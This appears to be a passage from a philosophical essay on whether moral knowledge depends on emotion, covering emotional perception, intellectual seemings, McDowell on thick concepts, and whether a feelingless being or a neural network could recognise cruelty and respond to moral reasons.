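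An experience of this kind can still be faulty because the emotion behind it is faulty. Hutton imagines Katherine, who holds no moral principle against homosexuality but feels outraged when she sees two men kissing, and so sees the kiss as wrong. Her experience seems to justify her belief no better than Julia's did. He concludes that the emotion must itself be justified. But an emotion can be justified if it is a fitting response to the non-moral information it is based on, and people can learn to respond fittingly without first having any justified moral beliefs, so the chain of justification can end with a fitting emotion.

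Robert Cowan objects that Orwell's guilt now seems to justify his belief by itself, so seeing the hanging as wrong adds nothing. Hutton answers that the emotion may need to be justified without being able to justify moral beliefs itself. If emotions have no evaluative content, as Deonna and Teroni think, and only a state with such content can justify a belief about wrongness, then Orwell's guilt couldn't justify his belief, but a visual experience enriched by the guilt could. This position is consistent, but it requires the visual system to extract wrongness from an attitude that doesn't represent it.

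Ana's case raises a difficulty about timing. Orwell's walk to the gallows lasted long enough for guilt to change how it looked. The supervisor's remark lasted only a few seconds, and Ana couldn't be indignant about it until she had heard most of it. Her indignation might make the laughter afterwards or his next compliment sound cruel, much as the whistles become words only on a second hearing. It is less clear how her indignation could have changed the sound of the remark itself.

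Hutton presents all this as a hypothesis. He cites studies in which emotions seem to alter how things look, but acknowledges that shifts of attention may explain the effects. He also admits that a simpler account is that Tolstoy just felt horror, with no change in what he saw or heard. If the hypothesis is true, moral perception in these cases depends on emotion. But emotion is the cause of the perceptual content, and another cause might in principle produce the same content, so the hypothesis doesn't rule out such an experience in a creature without emotions.

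### Intellectual seemings

Rationalists think the intellect can do what sentimentalists think only feeling can do. An intellectual seeming is a conscious state in which something strikes a person as true when she thinks about it, without her sensing or inferring it. It isn't yet a belief, so killing one patient to save five may strike a convinced utilitarian as wrong even though he believes it would be right. In the meeting, Ben might go over the facts and find that the remark now strikes him as cruel, although he has drawn no conclusion and feels no emotion about it.

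This proposal applies more widely than sensory moral perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daniel Wodak's argument that we seem to get justified moral beliefs from imagined cases, such as runaway trolleys, where there is nothing to perceive. Intuitions can be about imagined cases as easily as real ones, but so can emotions. The encyclopedia also reports Hutton's example of a reader who responds emotionally to a book about the brutalities of slavery and comes to believe, with justification, that slavery is wrong, though she has seen only words on a page. A transcript of the meeting could likewise make a reader indignant, or just strike her as describing something cruel.

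We probably can't tell by introspection whether seemings or feelings are basic, because a rationalist can call a faint moral reaction a seeming and a sentimentalist can call it a feeling. It may help more to ask what sort of truths we know first. In mathematics, someone who understands what circles and diameters are can see that a diameter always divides a circle in half. This is a necessary truth, and understanding it seems to be enough to know it. If our most basic moral knowledge were also of necessary truths, the intellect would be a natural source for it.

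Ben would then know that the remark was cruel because he grasped a general truth that covers it. But such truths are hard to find. A remark meant to make someone look foolish in front of others isn't always cruel, since friends do this to each other at weddings. The principle that a remark is cruel if it humiliates someone who doesn't deserve it is closer to the truth, but Ben would already need moral knowledge to tell what people deserve. If cruelty supervenes on base features, some complete description of the meeting guarantees that the remark was cruel. Nobody there could have given that description, though several of them might have known that the remark was cruel.

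This suggests that some basic moral knowledge concerns contingent facts about particular cases. Sentimentalists can explain such knowledge fairly easily, since emotions respond to particular situations and this may be their function. As with Prinz's theory, this explanation works better for danger than for cruelty. Rationalists can't rely on understanding alone to explain it. If they say that the remark seems cruel to Ben because of his other moral beliefs, they face the same regress as in Julia's case. They could appeal to innate moral principles, but defenders of such principles have said little about what they are.

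Training may be the rationalist's best answer. A strong chess player can look at a position and be struck by the thought that an attack will work, without having calculated it or being able to state a rule that covers it. Similarly, Ben's experience of many remarks might make this one strike him as cruel. That seems possible without affect, but this account departs from the traditional idea that the intellect sees moral truths simply by understanding them. It also makes an intellectual seeming look a lot like skilled recognition.

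### Fast recognition

Ben's belief that the remark was cruel is cognitive recognition, which is easy to tell apart from perception here because he reasons slowly. But suppose that after years of such meetings he comes to judge a remark cruel as soon as he hears it, is nearly always right, and isn't aware of inferring anything. The remark doesn't sound different to him, it doesn't seem cruel to him before he judges that it is, and he feels nothing.

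Ben's quick verdicts don't show that he perceives cruelty, because they could come from memory. Vance and Werner cite a finding that people identify briefly flashed words more often when the words have moral meanings, which they take to show that perceptual attention is sensitive to morality. Toribio replies that recognising a word also involves retrieving it from memory, and that related words make one another easier to retrieve, as "doctor" does for "nurse". Other researchers found the same effect with words for clothes and transport, and people presumably have no special visual sensitivity to either category.

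Ben lacks an experience in which the remark appears cruel to him. This would matter if he learned that the trainee and the supervisor had written the joke together. To someone who had heard the remark as cruel, it might still sound cruel, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Ben would drop his judgement and have no contrary appearance to resist. The word "cruel" might still come to mind out of habit, but the remark would not appear cruel to him.

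It also affects what justifies his belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases its case for sensory moral perception on James Pryor's view that an experience gives immediate, prima facie justification simply by making things seem a certain way. Ben has no such experience, so his belief needs other support. He knows that the remark was cruel as well as anyone does if beliefs count as knowledge when a reliable ability produces them, but if a belief must rest on something the believer is aware of, his verdict is at first more like a reliable hunch. He could better justify it by finding out what he was responding to. Once he can cite the supervisor's aim and the trainee's fear, and sees why they matter, an appearance of cruelty would seem to add as little to his justification as indignation does on Brady's account.

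Ben's quick recognition might even conflict with his principles. Suppose he believes that teasing is harmless if the victim laughs. He could still judge, from his training, that this remark was cruel, and he might give up the principle. So he could revise his moral beliefs without feeling anything like Tolstoy's horror, although he would have less reason to trust the judgement over the principle if he couldn't say what it was based on.

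The remaining difference between perception and recognition is therefore conscious appearance, which need not involve affect. Sensory experiences and intellectual seemings don't have to be pleasant or unpleasant, so a subject could in principle have them without emotions or moods, though not without conscious experience. A subject without conscious experience might still prioritize the trainee's frightened laugh, since Vance and Werner allow that attention can work unconsciously, and it might still classify the remark as cruel.

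## What a being without feelings could know about value

Ben recognised the cruelty of the supervisor's remark without feeling anything at the time, but he has felt pity, fear and indignation on many other occasions. His case therefore doesn't show what someone who had never felt anything could know. Suppose that Nora observes and reasons as well as Ben does. She sees colours and hears voices, but nothing has ever pleased, upset, attracted or repelled her.

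Nora might know that the remark was cruel. Even to think this, she would need some grasp of the concept of cruelty. She might also understand why the remark was cruel. And she might be acquainted with its cruelty, meaning that it is present to her in experience, as a jacket's redness is to someone looking at it. A child who trusts her mother can know that a remark was cruel without understanding why, so Nora could have some of this knowledge without the rest.

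### Johnston on never having been moved

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) claims that someone who has never been moved by the particular ways in which things are beautiful, charming or horrific is ignorant of those values. He calls them sensuous values, and they are very specific. There are many ways of being beautiful, as there are many shades of red, and most have no name. He compares these values to cherry red, which people have to see before they can make many judgements about what it is like. He thinks reasoning alone can't give us access to them.

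Johnston uses "affect" mainly to mean being drawn to something or repelled by it before judging it. He thinks emotions usually come after this attraction or repulsion. So his claim could be true even if Mueller is right that indignation comes too late to detect a wrong.

Johnston allows that we can encounter a sensuous value without being emotionally stirred. These values vary in degree, down to zero, and sometimes a cool appraisal is the appropriate response. A critic who has seen hundreds of horror films, for example, might calmly assess how horrific a scene is. This view can accommodate Ben's calm at the meeting, but Nora's lifelong calm remains a problem for it.

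Johnston describes a chess master who no longer cares about the game. He can still see deeply into a position and describe it in evaluative terms, but Johnston predicts that he will gradually see less, because his interest in winning used to direct his attention. This is plausible, though a master who analysed games for a living might keep his skill through practice. Johnston also mentions that chess programs could already beat every human player by brute calculation, without any interest in the game. So even if human players need affect to see what they see, finding good moves doesn't require it.

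### Why Johnston thinks affect discloses value

Johnston's main argument concerns how our desires make sense to us. In his variant of Quinn's radio example, a man has a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise. The urge may move him, but because nothing about turning them appeals to him, he will wonder why he is doing it. Believing that an activity is worthwhile doesn't always make it appealing. Johnston describes a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time, who begins to hear his words as if he were overhearing them in a bus station. He still believes the course is good for his students, but he has to force himself to finish the lecture.

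Johnston compares these cases with a man who suddenly becomes clairvoyant. Detailed convictions about what is happening in the next room arrive in his mind without any images or sounds. Even if these convictions are true, they will puzzle him in a way that beliefs based on hearing voices through the wall would not. Hearing makes his beliefs intelligible because it discloses what is going on next door. Johnston concludes that affect makes desires intelligible in the same way, by disclosing what is good about the things we desire.

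If Nora can cite the supervisor's aim and the trainee's fear, she knows where her belief about the remark came from, unlike the clairvoyant. She is more like the lecturer, who has reasons but no sense of their appeal. The lecturer still knows that his course is valuable, so his case shows that knowledge of value can outlast feeling. It doesn't show whether he could have acquired that knowledge without ever having felt anything.

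Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, objects that Johnston doesn't convincingly show that projectivism and dispositionalism explain his starting assumptions any less well than his own view does. Projectivists think that the world contains no sensuous values and that we project our feelings onto it, while dispositionalists think that such a value is a thing's tendency to produce certain feelings in us. Wedgwood adds that affect might disclose objective values even if we don't literally sense them.

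Wedgwood's second point affects whether we should compare Nora to someone blind from birth. The comparison is natural if affect is literally a way of sensing value. If affect discloses value in some other way, the comparison is less apt, and we would need a separate argument that nothing else could disclose value. Even if affect literally senses value, it needn't be the only way to learn about value, just as people can learn a table's shape by looking at it, touching it or measuring it.

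Vanello (2016), in *Emotion and Value*, shares the intuition that someone who has never felt amusement doesn't really know what an amusing thing is, however much she has heard about amusing things. He thinks that Johnston's account fails because of the theory of perception behind it, but he draws three criteria from this and other failed accounts:

1. The account must show why someone without affect can't learn what an object's evaluative property is.
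2. It must explain how affect makes our evaluative beliefs and motives readily intelligible, as Johnston emphasised.
3. It must allow for a difference between affect and sight. A mourner can distinguish the hurt she feels from the sadness of the death, whereas someone looking at a red jacket finds no second redness in her experience.

Vanello proposes that forming motives that make sense to us is part of what it is for a value to be disclosed. He also thinks that values are objective but depend on our responses, and that affect gives us the knowledge that grounds our evaluative concepts.

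The first criterion is probably the hardest to satisfy. A woman who is amused for the first time certainly learns what amusement is like. She plausibly also learns something about jokes, since being funny seems closely tied to amusing people. But if Nora became indignant for the first time at the supervisor's remark, she might learn only what indignation is like. To show that she had also learned what cruelty is, we would need to show that her concept of cruelty had been incomplete.

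### Rodogno's comparison with colour

In a 2016 chapter on robots in the collection *Social Robots*, Raffaele Rodogno argues that it would have been. Semler (2025) summarises and then criticises this argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can sort tomatoes from limes and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she can't grasp the connections between colours and states of mind such as calm or tiredness, which depend on how colours look. In Rodogno's view, she therefore doesn't fully grasp what "red" means.

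Rodogno thinks "morally wrong" works similarly. To use it correctly, a person must know how to attribute certain emotions, which includes knowing when they are warranted as well as when people have them. Nora could notice that people feel guilty about their own wrongs and indignant about other people's. But he thinks she would still miss part of what connects these feelings to wrongness, and so part of what "wrong" means.

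Semler replies that this sets the standard for having a concept too high, because someone can miss some of the inferences a concept allows and still have the concept. She cites Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived only in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about what Mary learns when she first sees red, but they generally assume that she already had the concept of red.

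Semler also doubts that the blind woman must miss these inferences. Other people can tell her that blue is calming, and she might work out that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Rodogno could say that she would know about the connection without finding it natural. But this objection seems less damaging in the moral case, because the connection between guilt and wrongdoing is easier to explain than the one between blue and calm. Guilt is about something the guilty person did, and it prompts apology and repair. Nora could understand why guilt suits a wrongdoer better than pride does.

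Semler's last reply uses a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no conscious experience. A zombie would use the word "wrong" just as we do, so she sees no reason to assume that a being without moral emotions must misuse it. Rodogno could accept this but reply that using a word correctly isn't enough for grasping the concept. Another problem is that the zombie, though it feels no indignation, has a state that does everything indignation does, such as holding its attention on the trainee and prompting it to object. If the example works, it shows that a being can use moral words well without feeling emotions. It doesn't show that a being could do so without any state that plays the role of emotion, and Nora may have no such state.

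### Knowing about pain from the outside

Nora can't fully grasp the cruelty of the remark without knowing something about the trainee's distress. Semler argues that we have a third-person concept of pain as well as the one we apply to our own. Ana isn't feeling the trainee's distress when she thinks about it. A being that had never suffered could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks such a being would know enough to work out its obligations and fulfil them, and points out that nobody possesses every aspect of a concept anyway.

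The claim that causing pain is bad differs from the other two because Nora couldn't learn it just by watching people. She could see that they will give up almost anything to end severe pain and conclude that ending it matters enormously to them. But she would need a further premise, such as that what matters so much to people is worth protecting. Someone in severe pain doesn't seem to need that premise to find the pain bad. So even if Semler is right about the concept, feeling may provide a starting point for moral reasoning that Nora would have to get some other way.

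Carissa Véliz argues that a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have felt every kind. Semler answers that people often can't extrapolate from their own experiences. Mel's ordinary sadness, for example, doesn't enable her to understand depression, and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the suggestion that it does. We also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

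These examples show that a little experience of suffering doesn't make someone an expert on all of it, but not that such limited experience is useless. Someone who has eaten only porridge can't imagine the taste of curry, but she knows more about taste than someone who has never tasted anything. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are conscious, and that her claim about beings without consciousness is partly speculative. Her case for Nora is stronger, since Nora is conscious and lacks only affect.

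### Testing Nora's understanding

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, offers a more precise account of what it takes to understand why something is right or wrong. Let p be the claim that the remark was cruel, and let q be the explanation that the supervisor used his power over the trainee to make her look foolish for other people's amusement. To understand why p, Nora must judge that p and that q is why p. In suitable circumstances, she must also be able to do six things:

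1. Follow someone else's explanation of why the remark was cruel.
2. Explain why it was cruel in her own words.
3. Conclude from q that the remark was cruel, or probably cruel.
4. Draw a similar conclusion about a similar case from similar facts.
5. Give the right explanation, q, when told that the remark was cruel.
6. Give the right explanation in a similar case.

Hills uses the fourth and sixth abilities to distinguish understanding why from merely knowing why. If Ana told Nora that the remark was cruel because it humiliated the trainee, Nora could know why it was cruel and repeat the explanation. To understand why, she would also have to be able to judge a new case. If a manager gave a slow worker a trophy for patience at the Christmas party, she would have to work out whether this was also cruel, and notice that it matters whether the worker had been joking about his own slowness all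 year.

Semler argues that none of the six abilities requires consciousness, because they consist in grasping relations between reasons, explanations and conclusions. But the list describes what a person must be able to do without specifying what enables her to do it, so feeling could still be necessary even though the list doesn't mention it. Similarly, a definition of reading needn't mention the senses, though people need sight or touch to read. Whether a being without affect could handle enough new cases is partly an empirical question.

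Evidence from people with unusual emotional lives doesn't settle the question. In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) examines arguments that draw on psychopathy, acquired sociopathy and frontotemporal dementia, among other evidence. He finds no compelling evidence that emotions are necessary or sufficient for moral judgement. This doesn't rule Nora out, but it gives us little reason to think she could exist. Making moral judgements also requires less than understanding them does.

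Hills also discusses Peter, an example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and recognises blatant cases. He can sometimes see why a subtler remark is sexist when women explain it to him, but he is bad at working out which new remarks are sexist. He seems to lack the fourth ability in part of morality. Nothing in the example suggests that Peter has unusually weak feelings, so people can fail this test for other reasons, such as having little experience of being the target of sexism.

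Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's conception is too narrow and can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A woman whose own boss used to mock her with compliments might know at once what the supervisor was doing, but struggle to explain it. Sliwa takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and doesn't think explaining is essential. Semler notes that Sliwa regards affect as one of several ways to achieve moral understanding, so this objection doesn't exclude Nora either. But Nora might be slower than the woman and might miss cases that nobody had yet put into words.

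First-hand experience could also help people judge how serious a wrong is. If the supervisor protested that his joke lasted only five seconds, anyone who has been humiliated at work would know why that is a poor defence. Nora could learn that people remember such moments for years, and that might be enough for her to reject his excuse. But she would know it only as a fact about other people, and she would need to learn many such facts.

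### From music to injustice

Nora most clearly lacks acquaintance with the values that concern Johnston most. One of his examples is the ravishing tone of Yo-Yo Ma's cello playing. Nora could hear every note and correctly predict which passages would move the audience, but nothing in the sound would ravish her. If Johnston is right that we perceive such a value by being taken with it, she has never perceived it and knows about it only from its causes and effects.

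The same case is harder to make for injustice. Suppose a firm pays women less than men for the same work. An auditor could discover this from a spreadsheet and conclude that it is unjust without first experiencing any particular sight or sound. Ma's tone is ravishing because of its specific character, whereas the pay scheme is unjust because of who gets what, and for what reasons. A feeling might make the injustice more vivid to the auditor without showing her anything she hadn't already established from the spreadsheet and a principle of equal pay.

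Johnston does connect sensuous values to moral ones. He says that experienced target shooters often wince and miss when they first try to shoot an animal. In his view, their revulsion discloses something about injuring a body, and learning to hunt involves learning not to attend to it. He contrasts this revulsion with an urge to turn doorknobs. People who feel revulsion at injuring others are disposed to keep feeling it, and what the revulsion discloses makes sense of that disposition. Nobody has a comparable reason to preserve an urge to turn doorknobs.

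But a medical student may feel the same revulsion when she first cuts into a patient, and she isn't doing anything wrong. Perhaps her revulsion correctly shows her that damage to a body is bad in itself. To know that the surgery is right and the hunting is wrong (if it is), she also has to know about consent, purpose and alternatives. So this kind of feeling may show someone a reason against an action, but not whether the action is wrong.

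Johnston's more general argument for extending his view is that considered evaluative beliefs summarise what affect has shown us over time, corrected by experience. They have authority over any single feeling because they take more into account, but that authority comes from feelings. On this view, the auditor's principle would depend on somebody having felt something, perhaps resentment at being paid less. Johnston suspects that good reasoning later may not be able to make up for never having been moved in the right way by the right things.

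That would be a serious problem for Nora, but the cello example doesn't show that it's true. A rationalist can agree that we have to hear Ma's tone and be moved by it, while holding that we know principles of fairness by thinking about what people can claim from one another. Johnston leaves open whether emotions are central to ethical knowledge, because his subject is the attraction and repulsion that usually come before emotions. His argument therefore gives us better reason to think that Nora is ignorant of specific kinds of beauty than that she is ignorant of injustice. Cruelty is a harder case, since it usually involves suffering, and feeling is the most obvious way to find out what is bad about suffering.

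### Learning from people who feel

Nora could try to fill the gap by asking people like Ana. Hills uses "pure moral testimony" for moral claims that come without supporting reasons, as when Ana says only that the remark was cruel. Many philosophers find it odd to rely on such testimony, even though people readily rely on others for train times. But Hills is unconvinced by the arguments that it can't provide moral knowledge. If Ana is reliable about such things and Nora has good reason to trust her, Nora can come to know that the remark was cruel.

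Erich Matthew Jones goes further, arguing that we should take seriously the idea that testimony is the *only* foundational source of justification for moral beliefs. If it is, Nora's moral beliefs could be justified in the same way as everyone else's. But it is unclear where the first people to give moral testimony got their justification. If they got it from feeling, Nora's knowledge still depends on feeling, though not on her own.

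Other philosophers accept that testimony can provide moral knowledge but think something is still wrong with relying on it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes Robert Hopkins, who holds that some norm other than the ordinary rules of evidence forbids it. Hills suggests that someone who relies on testimony lacks understanding. Her six abilities are more like knowing how to swim than like knowing a fact, and people usually acquire them through practice. Nora could practise, however, by judging new cases, comparing her verdicts with Ana's, and asking for an explanation whenever they disagreed. Hills allows that trusting other people can be a first step towards judging well oneself. The software in the meeting might be in a similar position if it learned the word "cruel" from both the verdicts and the explanations in texts by people who feel.

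Even a good pupil would have trouble choosing her teachers. Most of the people at the meeting laughed, and the Dowager Countess was as confident in her indignation as Ana was in hers. Hills points out that there are no accredited moral experts, though she thinks it may not be so hard to find someone with the right experience and judgement for a particular question. Nora has no reactions of her own to compare with other people's. But she can check, as people with feelings also have to, whether Ana has her facts right, whether Ana would react the same way if a friend had made the remark, and whether the Countess can give any reason why servants should keep quiet.

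Testimony also can't convey everything that people notice by feeling. Johnston says we can sometimes get across what is good about a song or a friend's manner only by having the other person hear or see it, and partly by having them feel as we do. Ana can tell Nora that the remark was cruel in an especially slippery way, because it was a compliment and the trainee had to look grateful. Nora can understand this description, but if the remark also repels Ana in a specific way she can't put into words, Nora won't learn about that from her.

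For moral purposes this may not be much of a loss. Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that people who haven't experienced a form of oppression can still understand how it works. Dror thinks it matters that the oppression hurts someone, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt feels like. The trainee can tell Nora that the remark hurt more than being shouted at would have. It is harder for Nora when nobody has told her anything, as when a new kind of joke goes round the office and the people it hurts laugh along. Ana might sense that something is wrong before anyone complains, while Nora would have to work it out from what she had already learned.

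## Tracking the features that make acts wrong versus responding to moral reasons

Suppose Nora works out that a new office joke is cruel, and the software gives it the same label. Their verdicts don't tell us what either of them was responding to. A person or a system can respond to cruelty in four increasingly demanding ways:

1. *Tracking a correlate.* Its verdicts depend on something that often accompanies cruelty, such as insulting words.
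2. *Tracking base features.* Its verdicts depend on what makes a remark cruel, such as the speaker's aim and his power over the victim.
3. *Treating base features as reasons.* It takes the fact that a remark would humiliate someone to count against making it.
4. *Acting on those reasons.* It holds the remark back, or objects to it, because the remark would humiliate someone.

The supervisor tracked base features without treating them as moral reasons. To mock the trainee, he had to judge which compliment would make her look foolish, who would laugh, and whether she would dare to answer. He may be better than anyone else in the room at predicting what will humiliate her, but her humiliation is part of the remark's appeal to him. A colleague might see her humiliation as a reason to object but say nothing out of fear. Another might object only because she wants the supervisor's job. On Arpaly's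 view, she deserves no moral praise for objecting, because she does the right thing for the wrong reason.

### A word detector in two workplaces

Tracking a correlate can go wrong. Suppose a detector labels a scene "cruel" whenever it contains insulting words, and we test it on 1,000 scenes from each of two workplaces. In each workplace, 500 of the scenes are cruel.

| | Cruel scenes with insulting words | Harmless scenes with insulting words | Correct labels | Accuracy |
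|---|---|---|---|---|
| First workplace | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 450 + 450 = 900 | 90% |
| Second workplace | 150 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 150 + 200 = 350 | 35% |

In the second workplace, friends insult each other for fun, and people who want to hurt someone usually do it politely. The detector works as before, but it now does worse than chance. Only a third of the scenes with insulting words were cruel (150 out of 450), compared with 90% in the first workplace (450 out of 500).

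Nobody could have predicted this from the detector's score in the first workplace. Another detector that tracked aims and power, but misjudged them in 100 scenes, would also have scored 90%. We could tell the two apart by changing the wording of the scenes while keeping the aims and power the same. Graff (2024) argues similarly in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that a system may have done the right thing so far only because its non-moral programming happened to match morality, so to judge its moral reliability we also need to know what it would do in other situations.

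A detector that tracked base features would still work in the second workplace if it could recognise them there. That may be difficult, because nobody observes an aim directly. Ana infers the supervisor's aim from his words, timing and past behaviour, which only correlate with it. If she learned that people in another office greet their friends with insults, she would stop treating insults there as a sign of hostility. The word detector can't make that correction, because it has no information about aims.

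### McDowell on cruelty seen from outside

Suppose a system is never wrong about base features. For every remark, it has a complete record of who intended what, who had power over whom, and how everyone felt. It would still have to work out which remarks were cruel. In his 1981 essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody could do this without understanding the evaluative outlook of the people who use the word "cruel".

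The argument concerns thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. "Cruel", "courageous" and "selfish" express thick concepts, whereas "wrong" tells us very little about what an act was like. Non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes and not beliefs, usually divide a thick concept into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes to Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare the view that someone who calls a remark cruel says that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and disapproves of it because of them. Croom writes in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that non-cognitivists infer that people can master such a concept independently of evaluation, because its descriptive part has a shape of its own. A "shape" is a real similarity shared by all and only the things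 that fall under a concept.

McDowell's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. If the division were possible, an outsider who had no idea why people condemn cruelty could learn the descriptive part by itself.
2. He could then tell which new acts they would call cruel.
3. But if we describe cruel acts without evaluating them, they may have nothing in common. A compliment, a silence and a late reply to a letter can all be cruel.
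4. These acts belong together only in light of what people care about when they condemn cruelty.
5. So the outsider might get familiar cases right, but he wouldn't know how to go on to new ones.

This is compatible with supervenience, because each cruel act may have base features that guarantee its cruelty even if the base features of different cruel acts form no pattern that an outsider could see. Debbie Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be divided must accept that they are shapeless in this sense. She adds that they must also accept holism, on which a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, and particularism, which on one common reading denies that morality consists of general principles.

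The third step is open to challenge. A compliment and a silence can both be meant to hurt someone who can't easily answer back, and an outsider could notice that. So cruel acts have more in common than a list of outward behaviour suggests. But this description fits cruelty only roughly, since an honest critic may also knowingly hurt someone who can't answer back. To exclude the critic, we would probably say that cruelty causes *needless* or *undeserved* hurt, and these words are themselves evaluative.

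Even if McDowell is right, understanding why people condemn cruelty might not require feeling anything. An anthropologist can learn what a community finds shameful without feeling ashamed of the same things. So the argument excludes anyone who can't grasp the point of condemning cruelty, but it excludes Nora only if grasping that point requires feeling.

### The reply from finite learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with how descriptive information changes our moral verdicts. We learn that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we change them back. A particularist can accept all this, because it shows that descriptive facts matter without showing that they matter according to a pattern.

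Their argument for a pattern concerns how people learn concepts. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets it out before criticising it:

1. People learn a concept from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to examples they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which the learners have latched onto.
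4. So moral concepts are not shapeless.

An objection comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of games. Tennis and board games seem to share no single feature, only a network of overlapping similarities. Suppose that games 1 and 2 share feature F1, games 2 and 3 share F2, and games 3 and 4 share F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four games still share the feature of being F1 or F2 or F3. Any four things share the feature of being one of those four, but that feature doesn't help us classify a fifth. With the feature Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe, we can check whether a newly invented game has F1, F2 or F3.

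Tsu also reports Jay Garfield's objection that any pattern our limited minds could learn would have to be short and clear, yet nobody has produced one that unites all games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people may recognize a pattern without being able to state it. Tsu thinks they would still have to explain how people do this.

The argument also has a gap that matters more for McDowell. He can agree that cruel acts have their cruelty in common, because he claims only that they share nothing an outsider could see. Perhaps learners' own reactions help them notice an evaluative similarity. If so, Jackson, Pettit and Smith would be right that there is a natural pattern, but it might be something like "what people with our concerns would condemn for this kind of reason". An outsider could find that pattern only by studying us as well as the acts, so McDowell would be right that it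 can't be seen in the acts alone.

### What a successful network would show

An artificial neural network is a program with many numerical settings, which training adjusts until the program gives the right answers for a set of examples. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, has suggested that such networks might help explain how people learn right from wrong.

Suppose we trained a network on thousands of workplace scenes, described without evaluative words and labelled by people as cruel or not. Suppose it then correctly labelled new kinds of cruelty in workplaces unlike any in its training. This would largely answer Garfield's objection, because the network would have learned a pattern too complicated for anyone to state. It would also be evidence against McDowell's claim that an outsider couldn't classify new cases correctly.

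A defender of McDowell might reply that the labels came from people who condemn cruelty, so the network wasn't an outsider. But McDowell's outsider also observes how other people use the word. If success alone shows that a system has acquired their outlook, nothing could refute McDowell. The defender would do better to say what else understanding the outlook involves, such as being able to explain why a surprising case counts as cruel. A network might label that case correctly without containing anything that could serve as an explanation.

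The same test would be less informative for a language model, because its training text is full of words like "mocks" and "humiliates". In such text, people have already done much of the evaluating. If a network failed the test, that wouldn't show that cruelty is shapeless, since the network might have had too few examples.

Holism is not a serious obstacle to networks, although it would be for a system that gave each feature a fixed weight. An audience, for instance, makes sincere praise better but makes mockery worse. Let A be 1 if there is an audience and 0 if there isn't, and let M be 1 if the praise is mockery and 0 if it is sincere. If a system scores how bad the praise is by adding a fixed amount for A and a fixed amount for M, an audience must always change the score in the same direction. But the system could use this formula:

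badness = 2M − A + 3AM

Here an audience lowers the score for sincere praise from 0 to −1 and raises the score for mockery from 2 to 4. Networks can learn combinations of this kind, including many far more complicated ones.

Graff raises a different worry, that systems that learn from examples may generalise in undesirable ways because they lack what Wittgenstein called a form of life. This means roughly the shared practices and reactions that people learn within. For example, the scenes from the first workplace fit both "contains insulting words" and "aims to humiliate" quite well. A child who is upset when her friends are upset may be more likely to notice the aim. This is a reason to expect the system to make mistakes, but it doesn't prove that training could never correct them. People who share a form of life also generalise badly, as Peter does with sexist remarks.

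Even if a network identified cruel remarks perfectly, that would not show that it treated anything as a reason. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* takes moral judgements to be about what is right or good in a sense that can't be reduced to anything else, and describes them as the point where thought becomes practical. The network might make no such judgements. Its output could mean only that a remark belongs in the same group as certain earlier remarks, and a company could use that output to find cruel remarks for a comedy programme as easily as to prevent them.

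### Semler's three abilities

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities, and argues that an agent could have all of them without consciousness:

- *Sensitivity:* the agent can identify the morally relevant features of a situation as morally relevant.
- *Recognition of reasons as reasons:* the agent takes those features to count for or against an action.
- *Regulative control:* the agent weighs these reasons and changes its decisions accordingly, and would have decided differently if the reasons had been different.

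In her example, Aleks can take a short path home that would lead to a bystander's injury, or a longer path that would hurt nobody. If he is sensitive to moral considerations, he notices that the injury matters morally. If he also recognises it as a reason, he counts it against taking the short path. If he has regulative control, he takes the longer path for that reason, and could change his mind if the bystander left. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For instance, someone may know that causing pain counts against an action but be bad at telling from people's faces when they are in pain.

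Semler argues that sensitivity doesn't require consciousness because there are many ways to get morally relevant information. People can see that someone is in pain, hear about it from others, or work it out. In her view, it doesn't matter how the agent gets the information. Her argument is convincing for facts such as who is in pain, but less so for identifying those facts *as* morally relevant, which McDowell thinks an outsider would fail to do.

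Her account of recognition is harder to assess. She says an agent recognises something as a reason if the information "features as a reason in evaluating potential actions". This is circular unless we can say what it is for information to feature as a reason. One suggestion is that the trainee's humiliation features as a reason against a remark if the system:

- gives it weight in many kinds of decision, including what to write as well as what to label "cruel"
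- weighs it against competing considerations
- stops giving it weight when something cancels it, such as the trainee's having agreed to the joke
- looks for missing facts that would affect how much it matters.

The software that labels the supervisor's remark "cruel" and then drafts his next joke on request fails the first of these conditions. A system that met all four would do most of what people do when they treat something as a reason.

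Semler argues that nonconscious agents can have beliefs and desires, and so can act for reasons. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and brings her passport when she travels to Zurich, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and her desire needn't feel like anything either. Semler concludes that if a nonconscious agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, it acts for a moral reason.

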